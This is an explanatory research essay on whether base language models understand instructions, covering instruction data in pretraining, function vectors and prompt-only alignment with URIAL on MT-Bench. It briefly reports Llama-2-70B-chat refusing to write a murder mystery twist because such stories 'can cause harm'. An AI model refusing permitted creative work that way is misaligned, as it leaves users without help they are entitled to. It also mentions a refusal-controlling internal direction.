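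A failure to respond can easily be mistaken for a lack of ability. The results are weaker evidence that GPT-3 understood *instructions*, because the labels don't contain any. Bilingual pages use that sort of layout, and a model could learn to continue it without understanding the sentence "Translate French to English". The comparison also covered only translation, because budget and time were limited.

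Reynolds and McDonell recommended that benchmarks report scores both with and without the cases in which a model doesn't attempt the task. They suspected that excluding those cases would close most of the gap between scores with no examples and scores with 64, but didn't test it. Some later evaluations include a related safeguard. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), a small second model extracts the final answer from the base model's output, so that untidy formatting doesn't count as a wrong answer. The second model isn't shown the question, which makes it less likely to supply its own answer.

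### Right answers after the wrong instruction

Webson and Pavlick asked models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to frame the sentence pairs. Instructive templates described the task ("Are we justified in saying that..."). Misleading templates described a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates added an unrelated remark, for example that boiling bonito flakes for too long makes the stock too strong. Null templates added no text. A model that uses instructions as people do should perform best with the instructive templates.

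Once the models had seen some solved examples, they did just as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. This held for every model, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with 16 examples in its prompt. But solved examples already reveal the task, so even a model that understood the instruction would have had little use for it. Without examples, the base models scored barely above chance whatever the template. As Webson and Pavlick acknowledge, that could mean that they didn't understand the instruction or that they were bad at the task. They may also have understood the instruction but failed to respond to it, so the test can't show whether base models understand instructions.

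T0++, an instruction-tuned model, scored 78% without examples when asked whether the first sentence was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored about 53%. In one comparison, instruction tuning seemed to make a model less sensitive to what the instruction meant. With 16 examples, the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 did significantly better with instructive templates than with moderately or extremely misleading ones. For T0, the instruction-tuned version of the same model, instructive templates significantly outperformed only the extremely misleading ones.

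The test also relied on an assumption about people, which Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) checked in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving similar items to workers on Mechanical Turk. When the text between the sentences was a complaint about inflections in Middle English, people still judged implication correctly 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. People evidently treat implication as the default task when they have no useful instruction, so a model that does the same isn't showing any special lack of understanding.

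People and most of the models did respond differently to misleading instructions. People did the task the instructions described, while T0++ and Flan-T5 (another instruction-tuned model) tended to judge implication anyway. GPT-4 was closer to people, though its results varied a lot between instructions. Webson and colleagues tested no base models. A useful test of base models would give them misleading instructions without solved examples, in a layout that had first been shown to get them well above chance.

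### Doing a task without describing it

In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) had models write instructions instead of following them. Each prompt described a friend who had read an instruction and written outputs for five inputs. It then listed the five input-output pairs and ended with "The instruction was". The 24 tasks included forming plurals and making a sentence more formal. To score a model's instruction, the researchers had InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, carry it out on new inputs.

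Instructions written by people scored 66.4% on average, InstructGPT's scored 43.6%, and the original GPT-3's scored 6.5%. This gap may not reflect a difference in understanding, because for several tasks GPT-3's most common "instruction" was "The friend's output was:", which continues the story without describing anything.

GPT-3 could do many of these tasks. Given five examples and a new noun, it formed the plural correctly 95% of the time. Averaged over all 24 tasks, GPT-3 scored about 63 at doing the task from examples and InstructGPT scored about 71, a much smaller gap than when the models had to describe the tasks.

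GPT-3's result therefore looks mostly like a failure to respond, at least to this one prompt under greedy decoding. Recognition requires GPT-3 to give "write the plural" a higher probability than "write the opposite", and neither of the study's measures tests this. Instruction tuning alone can't explain InstructGPT's success, since the smaller tuned models did about as badly as the smaller untuned ones. Honovich and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI had trained the tuned models, so the largest tuned and untuned models may differ in more than instruction tuning.

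The scoring itself could reward irrelevant instructions. For turning active sentences into passive ones, GPT-3's instructions had nothing to do with the task but scored higher than InstructGPT's. When InstructGPT received "The friend wrote the following output:", it often happened to rephrase the sentence in the passive.

### Instructions inside the network

Researchers can't always separate understanding from responding by looking at a model's output, so some look at its internal activations instead. Finding an instruction there isn't enough to show understanding, because a model can represent something without using it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, studied 17 instruction-tuned models with different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text). A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the activations at every layer, but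 the prompts substantially changed the computation at only some layers. Persona prompts did so at about 50% of layers on average, and safety instructions at about 7%. The safety instructions can still matter, since a small internal change can have a large effect, as with the single direction that switches refusals on or off. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a representation to learn what it does.

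In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) swapped the activations for one word of an instruction. A prompt might list "fruit: mango" and "metal: iron" and end with a request for the fruit. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations for "fruit" in the request with those for "metal" from a second run. In early layers the swap often changed the answer from mango to iron. After a certain layer it almost never did, presumably because the model had already processed the instruction and begun carrying it out. This is good evidence that the model follows the instruction, since the answer depends causally on the instruction word. However, they tested only Instruct versions of Llama, so it isn't evidence about base models.

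Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, did compare base and post-trained models. Their method extracts a *function vector*, a list of numbers that makes a model do a task when added to its internal state. It works as follows:

1. Give the model an instruction and a query, such as "Map a country to its capital city: Q: Egypt A:", and keep the prompts that it answers correctly.
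2. Record the average output of each *attention head*, a component that carries information from one token to another.
3. Replace the instruction with uninformative text, restore one head's recorded output at a time, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Add together the recorded outputs of the 20 heads that help most.

The researchers then give the model a prompt that contains only the query and add this vector about a third of the way through the network. If the model answers "Cairo", the vector has conveyed the task. In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

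Base models readily yielded useful vectors from solved examples, but vectors from instructions worked much better in post-trained models than in base models. OLMo-2's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, and these checkpoints show that supervised fine-tuning and preference training each strengthened the instruction vectors, while the final round of reinforcement learning made little difference. Davidson and colleagues conclude that learning from examples is more basic to language models and that following instructions requires post-training. "Requires" seems too strong, because OLMo-2's base model yielded instruction vectors that were weaker but not useless, and the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which learned partly from larger models, yielded effective ones. The poor result for the base Llama-3.1-8B may be partly due to adding the vector at the wrong layer.

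They also added vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. Accuracy rose almost to the post-trained level in three base models, while the Llama-3.2 models stayed the same or got slightly worse. The three that improved could evidently do the tasks when something other than the instruction specified them. These models lacked a strong connection between the words of the instruction and the task.

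This is the best evidence here that base models have some trouble understanding instructions, rather than only failing to respond to them. A prompt that ends "Q: Egypt A:" already calls for an answer, so the errors can't be explained by a model not recognising that it should respond. Instruction tuning may repair that connection directly. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites earlier work in which tuning adjusted attention heads to pick up relationships relevant to the instruction. But the evidence comes from about 50 simple tasks and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. A model of that size could also have a weak connection and still recognise the right answer when it appears beside a wrong one.

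## Which models still count as base models

The OLMo-2 base model, in which Davidson and colleagues found only a weak connection between instruction and task, had already trained on millions of instructions. OLMo 2's developers end pretraining with *midtraining*, a shorter stage on selected data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on, lists 17.0 billion tokens of FLAN in the midtraining mix. FLAN is a collection of language tasks, such as translation and question answering, rewritten as instructions with answers. According to *OLMoTrace* (2025), all the post-training data for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant comes to 1.6 billion tokens, about a tenth as much. (Each model trained on a sample from the midtraining mix, not the whole of it.)

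If anything, this makes Davidson and colleagues' result more striking, since a lack of instructions in the training data can't explain the weak connection. But if OLMo-2's base model had followed instructions well, that would have been poor evidence that a model can learn to do so by predicting ordinary text.

The source of a model's ability to understand requests matters for Jingfeng Yang's proposal, though it may not matter to a developer who just wants a useful assistant. Yang assumes that a model gains this ability by learning from natural language. If the ability comes from millions of instructions with model answers, developers have only moved instruction tuning to an earlier stage.

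### How instructions get into pretraining

People wrote instructions followed by responses long before chatbots existed. Exam pages print questions above sample answers, and people on cooking forums reply to requests for an egg-free tiramisu with recipes. Developers deliberately include some of this text in pretraining. For example, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a three-billion-parameter model whose first stage of pretraining includes GitHub issues and StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A model that learned to follow instructions from pages like these would support Yang's assumption.

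Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have posted a lot of chatbot output on the web, where crawlers collect it. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, note that for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, nobody can rule out training on other models' outputs. The web crawl behind Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, runs to the end of 2024, so it covers two years of such text. How much of the crawl came from chatbots seems to be unknown. A base model that picks up an assistant's manners this way learned them from web text, but post-trained models wrote that text.

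Developers can also add instruction data on purpose. Suppose a training document consists of an instruction q followed by a response r. Pretraining on the whole document minimises

−log p(q, r) = −log p(q) − log p(r | q)

The last term is the instruction-tuning objective, and the other term only trains the model to predict what people ask for. Training on a document made this way therefore does everything that training on an instruction-tuning example does.

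The same equation holds for the cooking forum, but answers follow requests less reliably there. The text after a request on a forum may be a joke, an advertisement or another request, whereas in an instruction dataset it is nearly always a good answer.

Filtering makes web text more like instruction-tuning data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a quality classifier trained to distinguish a sample of ordinary web pages from four collections of good examples, which include chats with language models and explanations written for laypeople. The developers discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The model may therefore train seven times on a page written entirely by a person, partly because the page resembles a chat with an assistant.

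*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining mix of 20 trillion tokens, for which a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of those came from rephrasing web pages. A rephrased page may not contain any instructions, but the model that wrote it was presumably following an instruction to rephrase it.

### What developers say they add

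Alibaba's Qwen models are the best-known case of base models pretrained on instruction data. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) says the developers added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining to improve in-context learning and instruction following, as they had with earlier Qwen models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger effort, in which Qwen2.5 models generated trillions of tokens of pretraining text in formats that included textbooks, question-answer pairs, and instructions. The developers don't say how many of those tokens were instructions, but even a small fraction of the 36-trillion-token corpus would far exceed any ordinary instruction-tuning set.

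Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages and introduced instruction and reasoning datasets in the last stage, which covered roughly the final 1.1 trillion tokens. The maths data in the second stage already included questions and answers from a Qwen model.

Ling 2.0, a family of models with up to a trillion parameters, is trained on some instruction-style data before instruction tuning. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the family, lists synthetic instructional data in the code corpus and generated questions with step-by-step answers in the maths corpus. The developers also convert some web text into question-and-answer form.

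The developers of Olmo 3 are stricter. They keep chats and question-answer pairs out of the main stage of pretraining, which covers nearly 6 trillion tokens. They say there is too little of this data to matter at that scale, and that it affects test scores so strongly that it could hide the effects of their other data. They add it in midtraining, which covers 100 billion tokens.

| Kind of text in Olmo 3's midtraining | Tokens (billions) |
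|---|---|
| Maths and code | 39.2 |
| Web pages and academic papers | 32.4 |
| Questions with answers | 13.9 |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3 |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1 |

Most of the instructions come from FLAN, but 1.1 billion tokens come from Tülu 3, a dataset built for instruction tuning. That is about 1.45 million documents, nearly 30 times the number of examples in Alpaca. According to *Olmo 3*, the purpose is to prepare the model for post-training, and the developers tested candidate data mixes partly by instruction-tuning models trained on them.

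Olmo 3's developers also removed the chat markers from the Tülu 3 conversations and joined the messages with blank lines, a format they chose after comparing it with special tokens. The base model was trained on a great many bare requests followed by a blank line and a helpful answer, so it is less likely to treat a bare request for tiramisu as an item from a phrasebook.

Developers disagree about the stage of training at which a model becomes a base model. Olmo 3's developers use the term for the model after midtraining. Hugging Face, in the model card *SmolLM3 3B Base*, uses it for the model after pretraining and counts midtraining on 140 billion tokens of reasoning data as part of post-training. Both models have already been trained on instruction data by the time they are called base models.

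### Models that do best with a bare question

If a base model has only learned to continue web pages, it should answer more often when the prompt looks like a conversation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this with 500 maths questions and six base models. They gave each model the bare questions, then put them in the chat format of Qwen's maths models and in the R1 template, which introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response was an attempt to answer the question, however bad, or just a continuation of the text.

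As expected, the Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template. The three Qwen2.5 models answered every time when given the question without a template. Liu and colleagues then scored two of the Qwen models on five maths benchmarks, using greedy decoding.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average score (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |
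| Qwen's chat format | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

For both models the bare question beats four worked examples by more than 60%. The scores for the R1 template obviously don't measure mathematical ability, since the same model gets 38.2% when asked plainly. (That template also requires special tags around the reasoning and the answer, so the conversation may not be what caused the collapse.)

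Liu and colleagues hypothesize that Qwen's developers pretrained the models on questions joined directly to their answers. They haven't inspected the data, but base this on an earlier Qwen report, which says that the maths models' pretraining data included a chat model's question-answer pairs. Maths questions are also easier for a base model to answer without a template, because web pages often print a solution below a problem. But the Llama and DeepSeek models were presumably trained on plenty of those pages too, and they still needed a template to answer reliably.

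Size doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 685 billion parameters, over 400 times as many as the smaller Qwen model, and it answered the bare questions least often of the six. Liu and colleagues therefore call it "a nearly pure base model". The description is plausible, but they infer it from the model's behavior, so it would be circular to cite DeepSeek-V3-Base as proof that pure base models don't answer bare questions.

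The result affects a good deal of other research. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) observes that most open attempts to train reasoning by reinforcement learning directly from a base model had used Qwen2.5, and that these models follow instructions well "even as base models". If Qwen2.5 had a head start, the findings of those experiments may not hold for base models in general.

### Conflicting impressions

The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24* (2025) shows that the label "base model" can easily mislead. It tested several models on a transcript in which a user asks a helpful bot for a synonym for "bright". All four sizes of GPT-2 failed. The smallest produced alternating speaker labels with nothing after them, and the largest answered with question marks. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which is smaller than two of those GPT-2 models, replied that brightness is a synonym for illumination, which is recognisably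 an answer, though not quite what the user wanted. When the user then asked for an antonym of "complicated", the model correctly answered "simple".

The post concludes that a sufficiently advanced base model can work as a chatbot without instruction tuning, and points out that the model card mentions no instruction training. But *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that every Qwen3 model was trained on the corpus with the synthetic questions and instructions, so the experiment can't support that conclusion. The improvement over GPT-2 could come from the instruction data, the far larger corpus, or both. The author acknowledges having made a similar mistake before with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had seemed to show the same thing but turned out to have had instruction tuning.

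Ling 2.0's developers had the opposite experience. *Every Activation Boosted* says that base models "often exhibit limited instruction-following ability" during pretraining, which can make test results misleading. The developers therefore dropped some benchmarks and adapted others, for instance by turning questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences. They report no measurements of the problem. Both accounts could easily be right, since the developers are describing unfinished models on many benchmarks, while the blog post describes a finished model's responses to a few prompts. Still, Ling's corpus contains instructional data, so including such data evidently isn't enough to make a model good at following instructions.

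Some researchers deal with the problem by using an older model. For their study of writing style, Milička and colleagues used davinci-002, the last model in its OpenAI family still available without reinforcement learning. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it is free of fallout. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human-written text. The base models continued it, while the instruction-tuned models tended to treat it as a problem to solve, summarising it or answering questions in it, unless a system prompt told them to continue writing.

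That is how a clean base model should behave, where "clean" means trained without chatbot output or deliberate instruction data. davinci-002's training data will still have included forums and exam pages. The model is also weak by current standards, so a stronger model with equally clean training data might follow instructions that davinci-002 fails to follow.

Most of the strong models available to researchers have trained on instructions or on text that other models wrote, and the models with the least of this data are mostly old and weak. Comparing an old model with a new one can't test Yang's expectation that larger base models follow instructions better, because the amount of instruction data has grown along with model size.

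### Separating the explanations

There are a few ways to find out whether a base model learned to follow instructions from natural text, leaked chatbot output or instruction data added deliberately.

Researchers can search a model's training data if its developers publish it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announces the release of the full data for OLMo 2. *OLMoTrace* describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens and highlights the parts of a model's response that match a training document. If a base model's tiramisu recipe matched a FLAN document, that would be a strong hint that the model had learned from instruction data. A lack of matches would mean less, because a model can learn the pattern of answering requests from an instruction dataset without repeating its wording.

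Early checkpoints are more informative. OLMo 2's developers released thousands of them, and Olmo 3's developers added chats and question-answer pairs only in midtraining. If a checkpoint from just before midtraining follows instructions, deliberately added instruction data can't be the reason, but leaked chatbot text or a filter that favors chat-like pages could be. Ruling out leaked text would require a corpus that ends before late 2022. If the model follows instructions only after midtraining, the chats and question-answer pairs are the likely cause, though midtraining also adds maths, code and worked reasoning, any of which might help.

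The most direct control is to train the same model with and without the data in question. Ling 2.0's developers did this for *chain-of-thought* data, which works through a problem step by step before giving the answer. They added it in midtraining and compared the two versions of each base model. *Every Activation Boosted* reports these scores for the smallest model, which has 16 billion parameters.

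| Test | Without chain-of-thought data (%) | With chain-of-thought data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, a maths competition | 2.1 | 43.8 |
| MATH, competition-style problems | 62.0 | 82.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 13.7 | 34.5 |
| MMLU, knowledge | 74.2 | 74.3 |

Both versions are called base models, but one scores about twenty times as high as the other on AIME. Knowledge hardly changed, as with Vicuna. The test shows that a small share of data added late in training can greatly change a base model's scores, but not whether that data taught the model to reason or got it to write out reasoning it could already do.

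Olmo 3's developers run a version of this control that uses less compute. They continue training a model on 5 billion tokens of the data they want to test, mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compare it with a model given 10 billion tokens of web text. In one such test, multiple-choice questions rewritten from Reddit threads raised the MMLU score by 3 points. In similar experiments, FLAN improved question answering.

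These comparisons measure reasoning, coding and question answering. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for open-ended requests, testing the same model just before and just after it trains on instructions. As a simpler precaution, Hewitt and colleagues included an early OLMo model in their experiments, partly because its pretraining data was cleaner.

### Who can test the strongest base models

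Outsiders can run these tests only if they have access to the base model. Several developers of open models release theirs. *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares Qwen3 with base models from DeepSeek, Google's Gemma 3 family and Meta's Llama 4, and *Every Activation Boosted* adds the base version of Kimi K2, another very large open model. With only the weights, researchers can study how a model behaves but not what it was trained on. OLMo 2 also comes with its training data, but its largest version has only 32 billion parameters.

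The base versions of the leading proprietary models are less accessible. Milička and colleagues worked only with post-trained versions of Claude, Gemini, and GPT-4 and its successors. They could also use GPT-3.5 Turbo in a mode that continues text without a system prompt, but that model had been through reinforcement learning too. There is no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now lets outsiders test the base version of its flagship model, so only the developers can check how well the strongest models followed instructions before post-training.

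## How far a prompt alone makes a base model follow instructions

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4-Base, a strong base model, on MT-Bench through OpenAI's researcher access program. The model got no further training, only a prompt with some rules and three sample answers before each question. It scored 7.96 out of 10 on the opening questions and 5.04 on the follow-up questions, while the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

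Making a base model behave as an assistant through its prompt is called *in-context alignment*. In this form of Yang's proposal, the developer has to describe everything they want in ordinary text. Most of the published scores come from models released in 2023 and 2024 that developers have since replaced, so the scores are out of date. How the models achieved them still matters, because Yang's proposal is most attractive if a base model follows the instructions in its prompt, and in these experiments the models mostly copied the examples there.

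### Borrowed answers

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tried this approach in 2021, with a long prompt of sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. According to Lin and colleagues, the prompt that Anthropic's researchers used in 2022 had 14 examples and was about 7,000 tokens long. They used it for context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. The prompt would have been too long for Llama-2, which could handle 4,096 tokens at once.

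Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, got by with less space by choosing different examples for each request. The method works as follows:

1. Take 9,716 prompts from Open Assistant, an open collection of conversations, and have ChatGPT answer each one.
2. When a new request arrives, use a search model to find the stored prompts that are most similar to it.
3. Paste those prompts and ChatGPT's answers into the base model's context, with the most similar last, until they fill 3,000 tokens. This usually leaves room for about nine.
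4. Add the new request, followed by the words "Here's an example answer", and let the model continue until it starts to write another question.

GPT-4 then compared the responses to 300 requests with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI assistant.

| Model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, no examples | 11.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, about 11 random examples | 62.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, about 9 similar examples | 78.4 |
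| Guanaco-13B, the first LLaMA tuned on about 9,000 examples | 76.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, full post-training | 84.1 |

Random examples account for about three quarters of the improvement, so the model benefited mainly from seeing any answers at all. Searching for relevant examples added the rest. However, ChatGPT wrote all the answers, so the data included some of the effects of another model's post-training, as with Alpaca.

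One of Han's test requests asks the model for a brutal roast with plenty of swearing. Sometimes the model politely declined, and sometimes it swore at the user. The search had retrieved two prompts that ChatGPT had refused, one for a dirty joke and one for instructions on cursing somebody, along with three harmless ones that it had answered. Han suspects that this mixture explains the inconsistency. That seems plausible, because the examples showed both refusals and compliance, and nothing in the prompt stated which requests the model should refuse.

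### One fixed prompt

Lin and colleagues dropped the search and wrote a single prompt for every request, which they called URIAL. It has four parts, in this order:

1. A description of the text. What follows is a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, with the person's messages under the heading "Query" and the assistant's under "Answer".
2. Rules, which they adopted from the standing instructions for Llama-2-chat. The assistant should be helpful, respectful and honest, give detailed and well-structured answers in an engaging tone, and avoid anything harmful. It may decline controversial questions.
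3. Three queries with answers. One asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, one asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and one asks about common types of renewable energy.
4. The new query, followed by the heading "Answer".

Without the new query, the prompt is 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. Because this text never changes, software can process it once and reuse the result.

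The sample answers are "restyled", meaning written in the style of a 2023 chatbot. The one on renewable energy greets the user, describes five energy sources in a sentence or two each, sums up, and offers further help. The answer about the friend expresses sympathy, declines, and suggests talking to somebody or going to the authorities. Lin and colleagues chose this style partly because ChatGPT often answered in lists, and partly because they had compared base and tuned models and found that tuning mostly changed stylistic words such as "Hello" and "However".

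URIAL's developers tested it on 1,000 instructions they selected. For 800 ordinary instructions, GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy. The other 200 were meant to provoke harmful responses, and ChatGPT rated the safety of those answers.

| Model and prompt | Average of all six | Safety | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, bare template | 2.90 | 1.57 | 3.16 |
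| Llama-2-7B, examples in a plain style | 3.18 | 1.97 | 3.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, retrieved examples | 3.72 | 2.17 | 4.03 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.29 | 4.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4.47 | 5.00 | 4.36 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.63 | 4.92 | 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.44 | 4.75 | 4.38 |

The last column, calculated from the published ratings, shows that Llama-2-7B with URIAL trailed the chat model almost entirely on safety. Mistral-7B with URIAL beat its own instruction-tuned version on all six qualities. People who compared 100 pairs of answers from the two Mistral models preferred URIAL's in 20% of cases and the tuned model's in 9%, and called the rest ties. URIAL's lead was therefore real but small, and it was over an early tuned model without much post-training.

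Some highly rated answers were unimpressive. Asked for a murder mystery twist, Llama-2-70B-chat declined because murder mysteries can cause harm. The base model with URIAL was more useful and offered ten ideas, but five of them were the same sentence with a different ending. In each, the killer was someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 gave the answer full marks and praised its "10 unique ideas". Lin and colleagues didn't recommend replacing post-training everywhere, and thought that coding and mathematics, among other things, might still need it.

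### The follow-up question

Lin and colleagues took only 8% of their instructions from MT-Bench and didn't score follow-up questions. Zhao and colleagues ran all of MT-Bench, including the follow-up questions, on more base models.

| Base model | With URIAL, first turn | With URIAL, second turn | Tuned version, first turn | Tuned version, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
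| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, which Lin and colleagues had also used, kept their lead on the first turn. The other models in the table fell well behind. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned version's first-turn score rose by about 1.6 points, but the base model's score with URIAL rose by only 0.1. This may be because post-training had improved, because a prompt written with the older models in mind didn't suit the newer ones, or quite possibly both.

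These scores don't support Yang's expectation that larger base models will follow instructions better. Averaged over both turns, GPT-4-Base scored 6.50 with URIAL, less than Llama-2-70B's 7.11. Its humanities score was surprisingly low at 5.93, while Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model, scored 8.08 with the same prompt. In mathematics, GPT-4-Base scored 5.98 and Llama-2-7B scored 1.60. GPT-4-Base surely knew at least as much about the humanities as Llama-2-7B, so it's much more likely that it failed to respond in the right way, which another prompt might have avoided.

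A more likely cause of the low second-turn scores is that every sample conversation in URIAL ends after one answer. If a user gets a blog post about Hawaii and then asks for it to be rewritten with every sentence starting with A, the request appears under the heading "Query", the same heading that starts each sample conversation. This gives the model little indication that the request is about the blog post.

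Zhao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o extend the sample conversations with a follow-up question and an answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. It reached 6.71 when they added three more two-turn conversations and labelled them as such. Mistral-7B-v0.2 improved less, from 5.55 to 6.31 at best. Adding six conversations instead of three brought no further gain. The tuned versions of these models scored 7.73 and 7.21, so the lack of two-turn examples explains only part of the gap.

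### More examples, or a little training

Newer models can fit far more than three examples in a prompt. Zhao and colleagues drew extra ones at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4 Turbo, and used up to 50 with Mistral-7B-v0.2 and about 250 with Llama-3.1-8B. First-turn scores on MT-Bench rose until somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. AlpacaEval results followed the same pattern, with Llama-3.1-8B winning 3.0% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo with no examples, 11.6% with three, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty.

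In translation or classification, by contrast, long prompts with many examples clearly help. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that in instruction following, a model can infer the style of the answers from a few examples, but that the signal is too weak for it to gain much from hundreds. This fits the idea that the examples bring out a way of answering the model already had, since the hundredth example should still help somewhat if the examples were teaching it something new.

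Choosing examples carefully raised scores more than adding more of them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth URIAL example, kept the one that gave the best MT-Bench score, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with one extra example and to 7.81 with three. These scores overstate the benefit because the search used the same benchmark. On AlpacaEval, which the search didn't use, the six-example prompt raised the win rate from 7.3% to 8.2%. Examples chosen for one model sometimes lowered the scores of others.

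Zhao and colleagues compared putting SkillMix examples in the prompt with training on the same examples. With up to 50 examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored almost the same on first turns either way. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting worked better for 3 to 30 examples, and training needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompts. This makes prompting a strong option for developers who have only a few good examples and don't want to change the weights.

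The difference again came from follow-up questions. Although all the SkillMix examples have a single turn, training on more of them improved second-turn scores. With more of them in the prompt, the model stuck to the single-turn pattern and its second-turn scores fell, eventually below those of the base model without any examples.

Zhao and colleagues found a possible reason when they compared the next-token probabilities of Mistral-7B-v0.2 with and without URIAL over 25 sample answers. The prompt changed the probabilities a lot for the first few tokens and then hardly at all. Training, even on three examples, changed them throughout the answer. The prompt seems mainly to get an answer started, after which the opening is enough to keep the base model going. That works well for a tiramisu recipe, but it helps less when a user asks for something that an ordinary continuation of the opening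 wouldn't provide.

### What the examples have to contain

Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of URIAL matter by trying every combination of its three examples, with and without the rules. With more examples, the first answers got better but the second answers got worse. The rules made no clear difference to either.

They then tampered with the examples, and recorded these first-turn scores:

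| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Queries without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without queries | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Answers shifted by one, so that each follows the wrong query | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other queries of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to queries of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Queries with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

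Queries without answers did harm, as one would expect of a text predictor. Answers alone worked nearly as well as the complete examples, presumably because they show what sort of text should come next. (With six examples the complete version pulled ahead, by 0.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, so the queries aren't useless.)

In the most informative test, Zhao and colleagues shifted the answers so they no longer matched the queries. The prompt still contained the same queries and the same polished answers, but both models did worse than with no examples at all. With six shifted examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1. Shifting the answers shouldn't lower the score of a model that can't tell which answers fit which queries. The result is therefore indirect evidence that these base models *recognise* whether an answer fits, at least when the mismatch is as plain as instructions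 for deep-frying a turkey under a question about something else. Matching topics might be enough for that, so the result isn't evidence of any finer understanding.

Zhao and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues, who replaced the correct labels in examples of classification and multiple-choice questions with random ones and found that performance barely dropped. The two results don't really conflict. If a task has two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, and even a wrong one shows the model which words can serve as an answer. Open-ended questions have no such short list of possible answers, and apart from style, good answers to them have only one thing in common, which is that they answer the question.

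An instruction-tuned model doesn't need a special prompt to follow instructions. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 7.92 on the first turn without one and 7.58 with URIAL. When Zhao and colleagues gave it URIAL's queries without the answers, its score fell to 4.29 because it sometimes tried to answer every query in the prompt. Tuning had evidently trained it to answer any question it was given, even one included only as an example.

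### A score of 6.61 without any examples

Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a mild repetition penalty, whereas MT-Bench normally applies no penalty and uses a temperature that varies with the topic. Zhao and colleagues varied these settings on Mistral-7B-v0.2. Under URIAL's settings, the base model scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL's prompt. Under other settings, the base model could do much worse without the prompt, while the instruction-tuned version did about equally well under all of them. Hewitt and colleagues' rules for Llama-2-7B had a similar effect.

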